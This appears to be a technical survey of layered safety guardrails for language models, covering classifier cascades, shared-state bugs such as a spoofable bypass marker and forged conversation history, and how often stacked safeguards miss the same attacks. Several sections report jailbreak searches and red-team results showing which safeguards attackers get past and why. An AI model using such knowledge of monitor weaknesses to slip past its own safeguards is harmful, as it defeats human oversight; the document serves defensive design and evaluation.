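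Widening the band from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side raised the F1 score on unfamiliar prompts from 0.478 to 0.573 and changed the other two scores by no more than 0.002. But escalating a harmful prompt that scores 0.1 would require a band of 0.4, and a band that wide would escalate much more of the traffic.

Sending everything to Mamba would also be a flawed solution. The unfamiliar test set was 97% harmful, so a guardrail that blocked every prompt would have scored 0.985, slightly more than Mamba did. Mamba's reported accuracy implies that it blocked about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts in the set. That share is uncertain because there were so few harmless prompts, but a rate near 40% would be far too high for most applications.

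The cascade costs less than Mamba alone but is slower. The researchers estimate $2.77 per million requests for LightGBM, $6.80 for Mamba and $3.58 for the full cascade on unfamiliar prompts. Mamba alone took 24 milliseconds per request, and the cascade took between 33 and 43, because LightGBM needs about 49 milliseconds for each prompt it reads.

Majhi and colleagues justify the design by reporting that two of their classifiers share only 23% of their errors. They measured this overlap between Mamba and a support vector machine, another word-based classifier, rather than between Mamba and the LightGBM stage in the results above. The overlap is also less reassuring than it sounds, because each classifier got about 4% of the familiar prompts wrong, and independent errors at that rate would overlap by only 2% to 4%.

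### Jev: a second check on the reply

When a request is uncertain, a cascade can also let the model answer and then check the reply. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested this in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, using Jev, a model that answers a developer's yes-or-no question with a probability. Jev guarded a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The comparison covered three systems. The first had no guardrail. The second, a single gate, blocked every prompt that Jev rated at least 0.5 likely to be harmful. The third, a tiered gate, blocked prompts rated 0.9 or above and passed those below 0.3 without further checks. For prompts in between, the model wrote a reply, and the gate blocked any reply that Jev rated at least 0.5 likely to be harmful.

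The test used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones, many of which contain alarming words. Unusually, the study counts separately where each request ended:

| System | Prompts | Blocked at input | Refused by the model | Blocked at output | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | Harmful | – | 193 | – | 527 |
| Single gate | Harmful | 698 | 5 | – | 17 |
| Tiered gate | Harmful | 661 | 12 | 7 | 40 |
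| No guardrail | Harmless | – | 3 | – | 247 |
| Single gate | Harmless | 24 | 3 | – | 223 |
| Tiered gate | Harmless | 1 | 3 | 6 | 240 |

Compared with the single gate, the tiered gate raised the miss rate from 2.4% to 5.6% but cut the false refusal rate from 10.8% to 4.0%. For example, the single gate blocked the question "What is suicide?" because Jev rated it at 0.59. The tiered gate let the model's reply through because Jev rated the reply at only 0.03.

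The tiered gate refused 10 harmless prompts, compared with 27 for the single gate. The whole improvement came from raising the threshold for an immediate block from 0.5 to 0.9. If the tiered gate had released every uncertain reply without a second check, it would have refused only 4 harmless prompts. The second check added the other six false refusals and stopped seven replies to harmful prompts.

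Of the 40 harmful prompts that the tiered gate answered, 29 reached the second check and passed. The other 11 never reached it because they had confident scores, below 0.3. In GuardChain, by contrast, most misses came from confident scores. The tiered gate's second check blocked 7 of the 36 replies to harmful prompts that it read (19%) and 6 of the 43 replies to harmless ones (14%), so it hardly distinguished between them.

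One possible reason is that Jev read the reply without the user's question. A short answer that looks innocent alone may be harmful as a response to a particular question. The labels may also exaggerate the failure, because "answered" means only that the reply contained no recognised refusal phrase. One of the researchers read 40 of the unguarded model's replies to harmful prompts and found that six were safe.

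Much of the benefit of two thresholds also disappears if the single threshold is well chosen. Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared tuned gates by F1 score, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts. The single-threshold gate scored 0.948 and the tiered gate 0.951. They tuned the thresholds on the same prompts they used for this comparison, and the tiered gate's small advantage was not consistent on held-out prompts.

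The tiered gate needed a second call to Jev for 79 of the 970 prompts, or 8.1%. The model also had to write a reply to each of those prompts before Jev could reject the reply. The study did not measure the time or money this takes.

### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI and Anthropic use cascades to detect rare but very serious misuse, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Almost all messages are harmless, and a system that serves millions of people cannot put every message through a slow judge.

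OpenAI scans every GPT-6 Astra conversation with fast classifiers that decide whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If a classifier flags the content, it goes to a second model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks any reply that falls into a high-risk category.

The first tier therefore sorts requests by topic rather than danger. Topic is easier to judge, and a harmful request about a pathogen reaches the second tier unless it looks unrelated to biology. The drawback is that ordinary questions from biologists escalate too, so the second tier has to separate legitimate work from misuse among people who use the same vocabulary.

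OpenAI evaluates the two tiers as one system, on deliberately hard cases. An outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gives some idea of the system's errors. SecureBio sent the model harmful and harmless biology requests with the safeguards in place.

| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% |

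The newer system missed half as many harmful requests but refused almost five times as many harmless ones. SecureBio counts blocks together with evasive replies, so the figures include the model's own refusals and cannot be split by tier. The misses also differ in seriousness. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment that the risk of replies that were not refusals varied a great deal.

The result also depends strongly on the prompts. OpenAI reports, as an early result, that its safeguards for the GPT-5.6 models caught 93.5% of key prompts that testers wrote for six new biological tasks. SecureBio found a much higher miss rate for a model of the same family. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary traffic.

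OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. With the classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts and refused 2.2% of harmless ones. Multiplying the model's 0.2% failure rate by the monitor's miss rate to estimate how often both fail would assume that separate training had made their failures independent.

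### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about costs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four systems that guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each replaces part of the one before:

1. The older system has one classifier for the request and another that reads the reply alone.
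2. The exchange classifier reads the reply together with the request that led to it.
3. The two-stage cascade puts a classifier about a third of the size in front of a larger exchange classifier.
4. The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the guarded model has already computed.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
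|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the researchers set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one. If a check by the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the small one takes about 0.33 on every request, and the larger one adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 on average. The first stage thus accounts for 77% of the total. Escalating less would have saved little, so the researchers looked for a first stage that uses less compute.

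The probe is the first stage, and it needs so little computation that the second stage, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, accounts for nearly all of the computation in the production system. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. If it had blocked everything the probe flagged, the system would have refused about 110 times as much traffic.

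The second stage does not simply overrule the probe. For escalated exchanges, the system adds the two raw scores with fixed weights:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks when the final score is above zero. A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the exchange passes. A probe score of 3 would raise the total to 0.3, and the system would block the exchange despite the classifier's low score. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than two ordinary classifiers did, and that combining them caught more attacks than either did alone. A cascade that replaced the first verdict with the second would lose that extra information.

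The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the share of harmless traffic refused must be about that or less. The paper compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first published version of these classifiers. Most of that improvement did not come from the probe, because the researchers' rebuilt version of the older system refused only 0.073%, and the two-stage cascade refused less than the production system does.

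The third column of the table counts serious failures rather than a miss rate. A serious failure is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the production system and found one such attack in 198,000 attempts. With a single event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the older system's measured rate. The testers' rewards and questions also changed between systems. The evidence for lower cost is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the production system is the hardest to defeat.

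The exchange classifier's result is relevant to the weak second check in the Jev study, where Jev had difficulty with replies that it read without the question. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the older system, which read only the replies, and 2 in 226,000 when the classifier also read the request. This difference is consistent with Jev's difficulty, though the failure counts are again small and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

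An average over all traffic can also hide which users get the most false refusals. Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Most users never ask about such subjects, so a biologist could meet refusals far more often than one request in 2,000. Anthropic accepts a similar problem in cybersecurity with Claude Fable 5.1. It chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, and expects its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch.

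## Separating the state that guardrails share

Guardrails can also affect one another through data that accompanies the text. A masker keeps a list of the names it has replaced, the application stores the conversation so far, and a gateway attaches labels to each request. This shared state can cause an interaction failure even if the stages run in the right order and each verdict leads to the right next step.

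Shared state comes in four kinds, which differ in who should be able to write the data and how long the data should last:

| Shared state | Example | Who should write it | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values handed from one stage to another | The masker's list of names and placeholders | The stage that creates them | One request |
| Conversation history | Earlier questions, replies and tool results | The application | One conversation |
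| Metadata and control signals | A marker that a check has already run | The pipeline | One request |
| Caches and logs | Stored verdicts, records of past requests | The pipeline | Many requests |

Many of the published faults come from software that got one of the last two columns wrong.

### Restoring names after masking

LiteLLM's gateway can mask personal data in a request, using the open-source tool Presidio to find it, and restore the original values in the reply. In March 2026, project contributor firestaerter3 reported in *fix(presidio): PII token round-trip masking/unmasking for Anthropic native API* that the restoring step never worked on one route to Anthropic's models. The model received placeholders as intended, but the user also received placeholders instead of the original values.

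One cause was that LiteLLM ran one copy of the masker on the request and another on the reply. The first copy kept the list of names and placeholders in its own memory, so the second could not restore the names. This is an interaction failure because each copy worked correctly with the data it had. The proposed fix copies the list into the request record, the data that accompanies a request from stage to stage.

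Another cause was an ordinary error in the masker, which looked up the original values using positions from the masked text. In "Ann met Bob", the second name starts at the ninth character, but once a six-character placeholder replaces "Ann", it starts at the twelfth. A list built from the wrong positions contains fragments of other words, so the restored reply would be garbled. The fix reads the values from the unaltered request, using positions measured in that request.

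Even a correct list would not have been enough, because one of the masker's functions masked replies again instead of restoring them, and other parts of the code did not recognise the format of Anthropic's replies. A test that checked only the text reaching the model would have missed all of these faults.

firestaerter3 soon replaced the proposal with a second one, *fix(presidio): PII token round-trip masking/unmasking*. An automated review of the new code warned that a list in the masker's memory could mix data from requests that run at the same time. Suppose the masker in the running example numbers its placeholders. One user asks about Maria while another asks about Tom. Both names become "name 1", the second entry overwrites the first, and the first user gets a reply about Tom. This is worse than an unrestored placeholder, because it reveals one user's data to another.

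LiteLLM's masker reduces this risk by adding a random code to each placeholder. firestaerter3 also moved the list into the request record, but the next review found a line that replaced the request's own list with everything the masker had accumulated. It is unclear how often requests could mix. firestaerter3 says LiteLLM creates both copies of the masker for each request, which would keep the lists apart, but the review describes one copy serving all requests as the standard configuration.

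A later version of the code removed a warning for requests that reach the masker without a request record. The masker would hide values in such a request that no later stage could restore, and the problem would not appear in the log.

### One blocked message, many refusals

AWS's March 2026 guide *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro* describes a guardrail that forbids any discussion of bananas. A customer asks whether a shop sells bananas and gets a refusal, then asks to book a flight. If the guardrail checks the whole conversation history, it finds "bananas" again and blocks the flight request too. It keeps blocking the customer's requests until they start a new conversation.

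In the clearest form of double-blocking, the guardrail applies its rule correctly each time, but the application has stored the blocked question and keeps resending it to the guardrail.

Even a low false refusal rate can then affect many users. Suppose the fast filter in the running example, which blocks 2% of harmless messages, reads the whole history at every turn. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten harmless messages triggers it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Once one does, the filter also refuses every later message. Over ten-message conversations, it would refuse an average of 10.4% of messages instead of 2%.

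The refusal text can cause the same problem. In AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the sample guardrail forbids heavy metal music, and its refusal message contains the words "heavy metal". An application that stores this message puts the forbidden topic back into the conversation history. Documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, includes a sample log in which a guardrail flags a model's refusal to explain how to make explosives, presumably because the refusal names the subject.

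Vendors recommend three different fixes. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guide to its guardrail toolkit, tells developers to add a message to the history only after it passes the guardrails. Strands Agents replaces a blocked question with substitute text and can do the same for blocked replies, though that option is off by default. AWS recommends checking only the latest message or a few recent ones.

Overwriting requires the software to find the right message. In GitHub pull request 1978, *fix: guardrail redact targets last user message, not trailing LTM context*, the developer giulio-leone (2026) described a case where Strands Agents overwrote the wrong one. The toolkit assumed that the last message in the history was the user's, but a separate long-term memory component had added background information about the user after the question. When the guardrail blocked the question, the toolkit erased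 the background information and left the question in place. The proposed fix searches backwards for the user's last message.

Checking only the latest message also needs care. In Amazon's service, a developer can mark the parts of a conversation that the guardrail should read. According to one passage of AWS's guide, once any part is marked, the guardrail skips the rest, but according to another, a word filter still reads unmarked text. If the second passage is right, marking the flight question would not help the banana customer when the rule is a word filter, so a builder should test this case.

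The larger drawback is that a harmful request can develop over several messages, each of which looks harmless alone. AWS acknowledges this, but still suggests starting with a single turn and adjusting the number of turns to suit the application. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report for the AI module of the website system Drupal, treats the same behaviour as a fault. Two of the module's guardrails receive the full history but check only the last message, so the rules don't apply consistently across the conversation.

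OpenAI's repair largely avoids this conflict. If the history contains only messages that passed, a judge can read all of it without encountering old violations. However, the judge then has no evidence of earlier blocked attempts, even if the user has already made five. This is an advantage when the block was a mistake, as with the malware question in the first double-blocking example.

### Signals that switch a check off

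Stages often pass each other metadata about what has already happened. For example, a marker showing that a check has run can prevent the pipeline from running it twice. If people outside the pipeline can set the marker, they can make the pipeline skip the check.

A flaw of this kind affected Next.js, a framework for building websites. Next.js lets developers run code called middleware before a request reaches a page, and some websites use it to check whether a visitor has logged in. Middleware can also send requests to the website, which could start an endless loop. According to Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025), Next.js prevented this with an internal marker that made it skip the middleware. Next.js also accepted the marker on requests from outside, so an outsider could avoid the login check.

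Vercel, the company behind Next.js, rated the flaw (CVE-2025-29927) critical. The middleware and the loop protection each worked as intended, but Next.js trusted the marker regardless of its source. The repaired version validates the marker and removes it if validation fails. Operators who could not upgrade could remove the marker before requests reached Next.js.

The flaw affected websites that ran Next.js on their own servers. Those hosted by Vercel, Netlify or Cloudflare Workers were safe because these services route requests in a separate system. Vercel acknowledges that this protection was incidental in its case. It also advises developers against protecting a page with middleware alone, since a second check at the page would still work if a request skipped the first.

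Conversation history can also act as a control signal. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* explains that an agent trusts its history, which may contain text, tool calls and tool results. If a caller can write to that history, a forged entry could misrepresent what a tool returned or influence what the agent does next. The guide therefore advises developers to build the history from their own application's records, not from data supplied by callers.

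AWS applies similar reasoning to an agent's long-term memory, which can take in information from users, tools, other agents and summaries of older records. AWS recommends validating all four sources, since checking only user input would leave the other three unchecked.

Amazon's service reports the same reason for stopping whether it masks a name in a reply or blocks a request. An application that always treats this signal as a block would discard masked replies that are still usable. To tell the two apart, the application has to read the guardrail's detailed trace.

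### Changes after approval

A verdict can also become invalid because a later stage changes something it depended on. *HTTP filters*, part of the documentation for the widely used web proxy Envoy, warns about this. Envoy chooses a destination for each request and stores the choice. An authorization filter can then apply that destination's access rules. If a later filter clears the stored choice, Envoy chooses again and may send the request to a destination whose rules the authorization filter never applied.

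Suppose route A is open to all employees and route B only to administrators. The authorization filter approves an employee's request for route A. A later filter changes the request so that it matches route B, and the employee gains access to route B. The approval was correct for route A, and the later filter was permitted to change the request.

Envoy suggests that builders put filters that affect the destination before authorization, or apply one set of rules to all destinations. If a destination has to change after authorization, builders should consider running the authorization check again.

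The same danger exists when a gateway switches to another model because the first is unavailable. A masker might be unnecessary for a model on the company's own servers but essential for an outside provider. The *External authorization* documentation for agentgateway, a gateway for AI traffic, describes a check that developers can attach to the destination itself. The check runs after the gateway has selected the destination, so it still applies when the gateway switches to a substitute.

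### Reusing a stored verdict

To save time and money, some pipelines store the verdicts of model judges and reuse them when the same request returns. The cache identifies each stored verdict by a key. Let *k*(*r*) be the key for request *r*, and *v*(*r*) the verdict the guardrail would give if it ran. Reuse is safe only if

*k*(*r*) = *k*(*s*) implies *v*(*r*) = *v*(*s*)

for any two requests *r* and *s*. In other words, the key has to include everything that can affect the verdict.

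agentgateway gives this rule for its cache of authorization decisions. If the decision depends on the requested page and the user's credentials, the key must contain both. If it contains only the page, the gateway could reuse one user's permission for somebody else. When the gateway cannot compute a key, it asks the authorization service for a new decision and doesn't store the result.

In the running example, the judge reads the conversation as well as the latest message. Suppose the cache uses only the latest message as its key. One user writes "Yes, send it" about a birthday invitation, and the judge allows the request. Another user writes the same words about a threatening letter. The cache returns the first verdict, so the judge never reads the second conversation.

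Cisco's *Verdict cache* describes a cache key that avoids this mistake by combining the type of judge, the model behind it, the direction of the text and the full content that the judge reads. The direction records whether the text is a prompt, a reply or a tool call, which matters when a rule applies only to replies. Each entry also stores a generation number, which presumably lets the operator discard old verdicts after changing a policy.

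NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails stores the answers of three kinds of safety model. It reuses an answer only when the new prompt exactly matches an earlier one, apart from differences in spacing, according to NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache*. If several servers share the traffic, each keeps its own cache, so the same request could get a stored answer from one server and a fresh one from another.

If a judge gives varying answers to the same text, a cache keeps returning whichever answer came first. A user who resends a blocked request is blocked again instead of getting another chance to pass. Either answer, including a mistaken pass, lasts until the cache entry expires or the server removes it to make room.

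### Logs that expose what the guardrails protect

Logs can end up containing data that other stages were supposed to protect. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case of this from March 2026. The gateway keeps each request's headers, which may include secret keys, in the request record, and LiteLLM did not intend this internal data to reach the logs.

A custom guardrail in LiteLLM could return the whole request record instead of a short verdict. LiteLLM's logging code then recorded this result without removing the headers, so secret keys could appear in plain text in spending logs and in traces, the detailed records developers use for monitoring. Anyone with access to those systems could read the keys.

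The fault did not interrupt or alter any model call, so it was not noticeable in ordinary use. LiteLLM lists the fault's duration as unknown. It fixed the fault in version 1.82.3 and advised affected customers to replace any keys that might have appeared in the logs.

The same problem could affect firestaerter3's proposal to put the masker's list in the request record. That list contains the original names, and a guardrail that returns the whole record would also send the list to the logging code. LiteLLM's report mentions headers but not lists of masked values, so a builder who uses both features should check what the logs contain.

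Amazon's service has a similar problem. Developers can tell masking from blocking only by reading the trace, which also includes the values that the guardrail masked. AWS advises developers to treat the trace as sensitive and keep it out of ordinary logs. An application that logs every trace would store the personal data that the guardrail had removed from the reply.

Masking personal data in logs can damage the reply. In *Clean traces, untouched answers* (August 2026), Fernandes tested a LiteLLM setting meant to mask personal data only in logs. The setting masked the name and email address in the logged question, but the model repeated both in its answer, which was logged unmasked. When Fernandes extended the setting to cover answers, the log no longer contained the personal data, but the user also received placeholders in the reply.

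The model could have written those placeholders itself if it had received a masked question. To rule this out, Fernandes asked for only the first letter of Maria Alvarez's first name. The model answered "M", so it had received the real name. The code confirmed that LiteLLM always masked answers before they left the gateway, even when the builder had chosen to mask only logs.

After the model answers, Fernandes's repair copies the answer and masks only the copy that goes to the log. The typical response time was 0.77 seconds, compared with 0.74 without masking. An earlier version made the gateway wait for each masking call, which raised the time to between 0.97 and 1.10 seconds. These figures come from a few requests sent one after another, so they do not predict the delay under heavy traffic.

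### The cost of keeping state separate

Taken together, the repairs support four design rules:

- Keep the original text unchanged, and let stages that rewrite it work on copies.
- Tie temporary data to one request. Envoy, for example, lets its filters share data within a single request.
- Accept control signals only from inside the pipeline, and remove any that arrive from outside.
- Record which text each verdict concerns, so that a later change shows which verdicts no longer apply.

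Keeping the original increases privacy risk because the pipeline holds the personal data for longer. Letting every stage read the original would also defeat the purpose of placing a masker before an outside judge. The original therefore needs its own access rules, and each stage should receive only the version it needs.

Recording everything each stage read would create another store of sensitive text, and OpenAI advises developers to avoid keeping blocked content. AWS's trace includes a useful alternative, a count of how much text the guardrail checked. In one example, it checked 39 of 72 characters. The count contains no user text but shows that part of the message went unchecked, though not which part.

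The simplest way to avoid outdated verdicts is for every stage to read everything again at every turn, but the cost grows quickly. In a conversation of *n* user messages of equal length, a guardrail that reads only the latest message reads *n* messages in total. One that rereads all the user's messages each time reads

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

Over a 20-message conversation, a guardrail that reads each message once reads 20 messages in total, while one that rereads the whole history each time reads 210. A guardrail that reads the latest three messages each time would read 57. Amazon charges for its guardrails by the amount of text and the number of safeguards, so rereading increases both the bill and the delay. An exact-match cache helps little, because every new message changes the history and therefore the cache key.

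Once a word filter has passed a message, it needs to check it again only if the message or the word list has changed. A judge that looks for attacks spread over several turns, however, needs to reread earlier messages even if they haven't changed. After a rewrite, the read and write test identifies the checks whose verdicts may no longer hold, so the pipeline can repeat only those.

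## Predicting the whole pipeline from its parts

A builder who has measured each stage will want to estimate the error rates of the whole pipeline before assembling it. Multiplying the stages' miss rates can give too low an estimate, because a harmful request that gets past one check is often hard for the other too. In the running example, the fast filter misses 20% of harmful requests and the judge misses 10%, which gives the 2% already mentioned. This calculation assumes that the filter also misses 20% of the harmful requests that get past the judge.

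### The exact formula for two stages

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the miss rates of two stages that read the same requests, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the stages miss requests independently and positive if they tend to miss the same ones. The share of harmful requests that both miss is

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

This follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the covariance of the two stages is the joint miss rate minus *p*₁*p*₂, and the standard deviation of each stage is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and rearranging that gives the formula. The formula is exact, so any error in the result comes from the inputs.

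For miss rates of 0.20 and 0.10, the square root is √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.12. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the judge alone would miss 100.

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Missed by both, per 1,000 | The judge's misses that the filter catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.67 | 0.10 | 100 | 0 |

The correlation cannot exceed 0.67 here, because the two stages cannot jointly miss more than the judge does. A value of 0.5 is therefore closer to complete overlap than it looks.

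At a correlation of 0.5, four times as many harmful requests get through as the multiplication predicts. The pair still does better than the judge alone, missing 8% of harmful requests instead of 10%. A correlated second stage is therefore still useful whenever it catches something the first one missed. Whether 20 extra catches per 1,000 harmful requests justify the stage depends on what it costs.

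When the two stages tend to make the same mistakes, the pipeline protects less but also refuses fewer harmless requests. Under the any-block rule, the false refusal rate is the sum of the two stages' rates minus the share of harmless requests that both block. With the filter at 2% and the judge at 5%, the combined rate is 6.9% if the errors are independent and 5.4% if their correlation is 0.5.

### Why separate stages miss the same requests

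Two stages can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explain this with two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for attacks. Some attacks are harder to detect than others. If *θ*_A(*x*) and *θ*_B(*x*) are the chances that detectors A and B miss attack *x*, and *P*(*x*) is the chance that the next attack is *x*, then

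P(both miss) = Σ *P*(*x*)*θ*_A(*x*)*θ*_B(*x*) = *Q*_A*Q*_B + cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B),

where *Q*_A and *Q*_B are the detectors' average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for one detector are also hard for the other.

Suppose half the harmful requests in the running example are plain and half are disguised, and the filter and judge miss requests independently within each group. The invented rates below keep the filter's overall miss rate at 20% and the judge's at 10%.

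| Requests | Filter misses | Judge misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Disguised | 35% | 18% | 6.3% |
| All | 20% | 10% | 3.2% |

The joint miss rate is 3.2% instead of 2% only because both stages miss disguised requests more often. If every attacker used a disguise, the rate would be 6.3%. The calculation therefore depends on the mix of requests, which attackers can change.

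Different strengths have the opposite effect. If the judge missed 18% of plain requests and 2% of disguised ones, its overall miss rate would still be 10%, but the pair would miss only 0.8%. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a pair can do better than independence. The best pair would have no misses in common, and the two best individual detectors may not make the best pair.

They recommend measuring each detector by type of attack, which also gives an upper limit on a pair's miss rate without assuming that the detectors miss independently. For each type, a pair can't miss more than its better member does. With the complementary judge, the better detector for each type misses 5% of plain requests and 2% of disguised ones, so the pair misses at most 3.5% overall. A masker in front of the judge could invalidate this limit.

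### Independent programmers, shared errors

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. The system would run several versions side by side and accept the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

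Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked independently, from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program they had tested extensively.

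Six versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight versions failed together. GuardChain's classifiers also made errors that were rare individually but overlapped far more than chance would explain.

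Some shared errors came from similar misunderstandings. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Programmers at different universities shared some of the failures, so similar teaching at one university could not explain them all. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

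They tested one small program and did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and Strigini report that in such experiments the combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single versions. But developing or training two guardrail stages separately does not prove that they fail independently.

### Two judges compared with a judge and a rule list

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that the kind of stage in an AI agent's guardrails matters more than who made it. Yang tested a list of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 labelled actions that an agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a database. Of these actions, 560 should be blocked.

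| Pair | Miss rates alone | Predicted by multiplying | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between these two judges' misses. Adding the second judge still halved the miss rate, from 10.5% to 5.2%, but this was a much smaller drop than multiplying their miss rates would predict. Using judges from different companies did not fix the correlation. Misses by a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, were about as strongly correlated with the other judges' misses as those of judges from the same company were with each other.

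The result for the patterns is encouraging, but Yang does not claim that they fail independently of the judges. The formal test of independence was inconclusive, partly because there were so few joint misses. The data also came from Yang's own guardrail project, which had used part of it to tune or extend the patterns. The default patterns do not target cloud services, and they missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in that part of the data. On a set of risky commands from another research team, all the guardrails missed most cases, and the misses of the patterns and judges overlapped considerably. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the guardrails.

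The study also shows why a more accurate stage may not improve the pipeline. Adding rules for cloud services lowered the pattern list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations as misses. But with any three of the judges already in place, the added rules caught nothing more, because the actions the judges still missed were not the ones the new rules covered. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, caught a few that three judges had missed.

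Even the miss rate of a single stage can depend on what happens elsewhere in the pipeline. One judge escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those escalations counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. Yang had no data on the human reviewers, so neither figure is right for every pipeline. Switching between the two ways of counting reversed five of the study's conclusions.

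### Seven safeguards, measured alone and together

The correlation formula describes stages that give separate verdicts on the same request. It does not cover a stage that changes what the others receive, or an attacker who adapts to the whole pipeline. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*. The revised version, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, replaced the main experiment and several conclusions.

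In the revised experiment, the researchers used seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an openly available model, and later repeated the work with Llama 2. An automated search looked for wordings that would make the model help with 100 harmful tasks from a public benchmark. The researchers ran the search against each safeguard separately, three times with different random choices, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard. They also sent 100 harmless requests on similar subjects. The table gives the results for Vicuna.

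| Safeguard | What it does | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with statistically unusual word fragments | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the model's input | 75% | 15% |
| Mid-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 26% |
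| Guard model | Classifies requests and replies | 3% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs altered copies of the request and returns a reply that agrees with the majority | 65% | 20% |

Only the guard model stopped most of these attacks. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five made no detectable difference. At least four of those five had worked against some simpler attack. The likelihood filter, for example, blocked every prompt of an older type but none of the fluent prompts this search produced.

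Alotaibi and colleagues then separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared tasks:** whether separate attacks on two safeguards succeed at the same harmful tasks.
- **Shared prompts:** whether two safeguards fail on exactly the same prompt. This is the quantity in the correlation formula.
- **The assembled pipeline:** how often an attack aimed at all the safeguards together succeeds.

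### What the correlations measured

For shared tasks, the 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. These figures are little evidence that the safeguards have the same weaknesses, because repeated runs of the attack with no safeguard present had a correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded this baseline by more than 0.03, and the three estimates behind the baseline varied by 0.09.

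The main reason is that some harmful tasks are easier to get Vicuna to do than others. Adjusting for the difficulty of each task removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment gives no evidence that any two of them share a particular weakness. Reporting only the correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 would have attributed to the safeguards an effect that comes mostly from the model and the benchmark.

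Noise in the grading does not explain the baseline either. A model judge decided whether each reply was harmful, and repeated gradings of the same replies had a correlation of 0.93. The judge did make mistakes, and a human annotator found more harmful replies than it did on a sample weighted towards difficult cases. But using the human labels where available did not change the conclusion about the pairs.

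The earlier version of the study had no such baseline and reported shared failures in all 15 pairs it could measure. It also used the same random choices in attacks on different safeguards. When neither of two safeguards affected the search, the attack produced the same prompts twice, which made the safeguards look more alike than they were.

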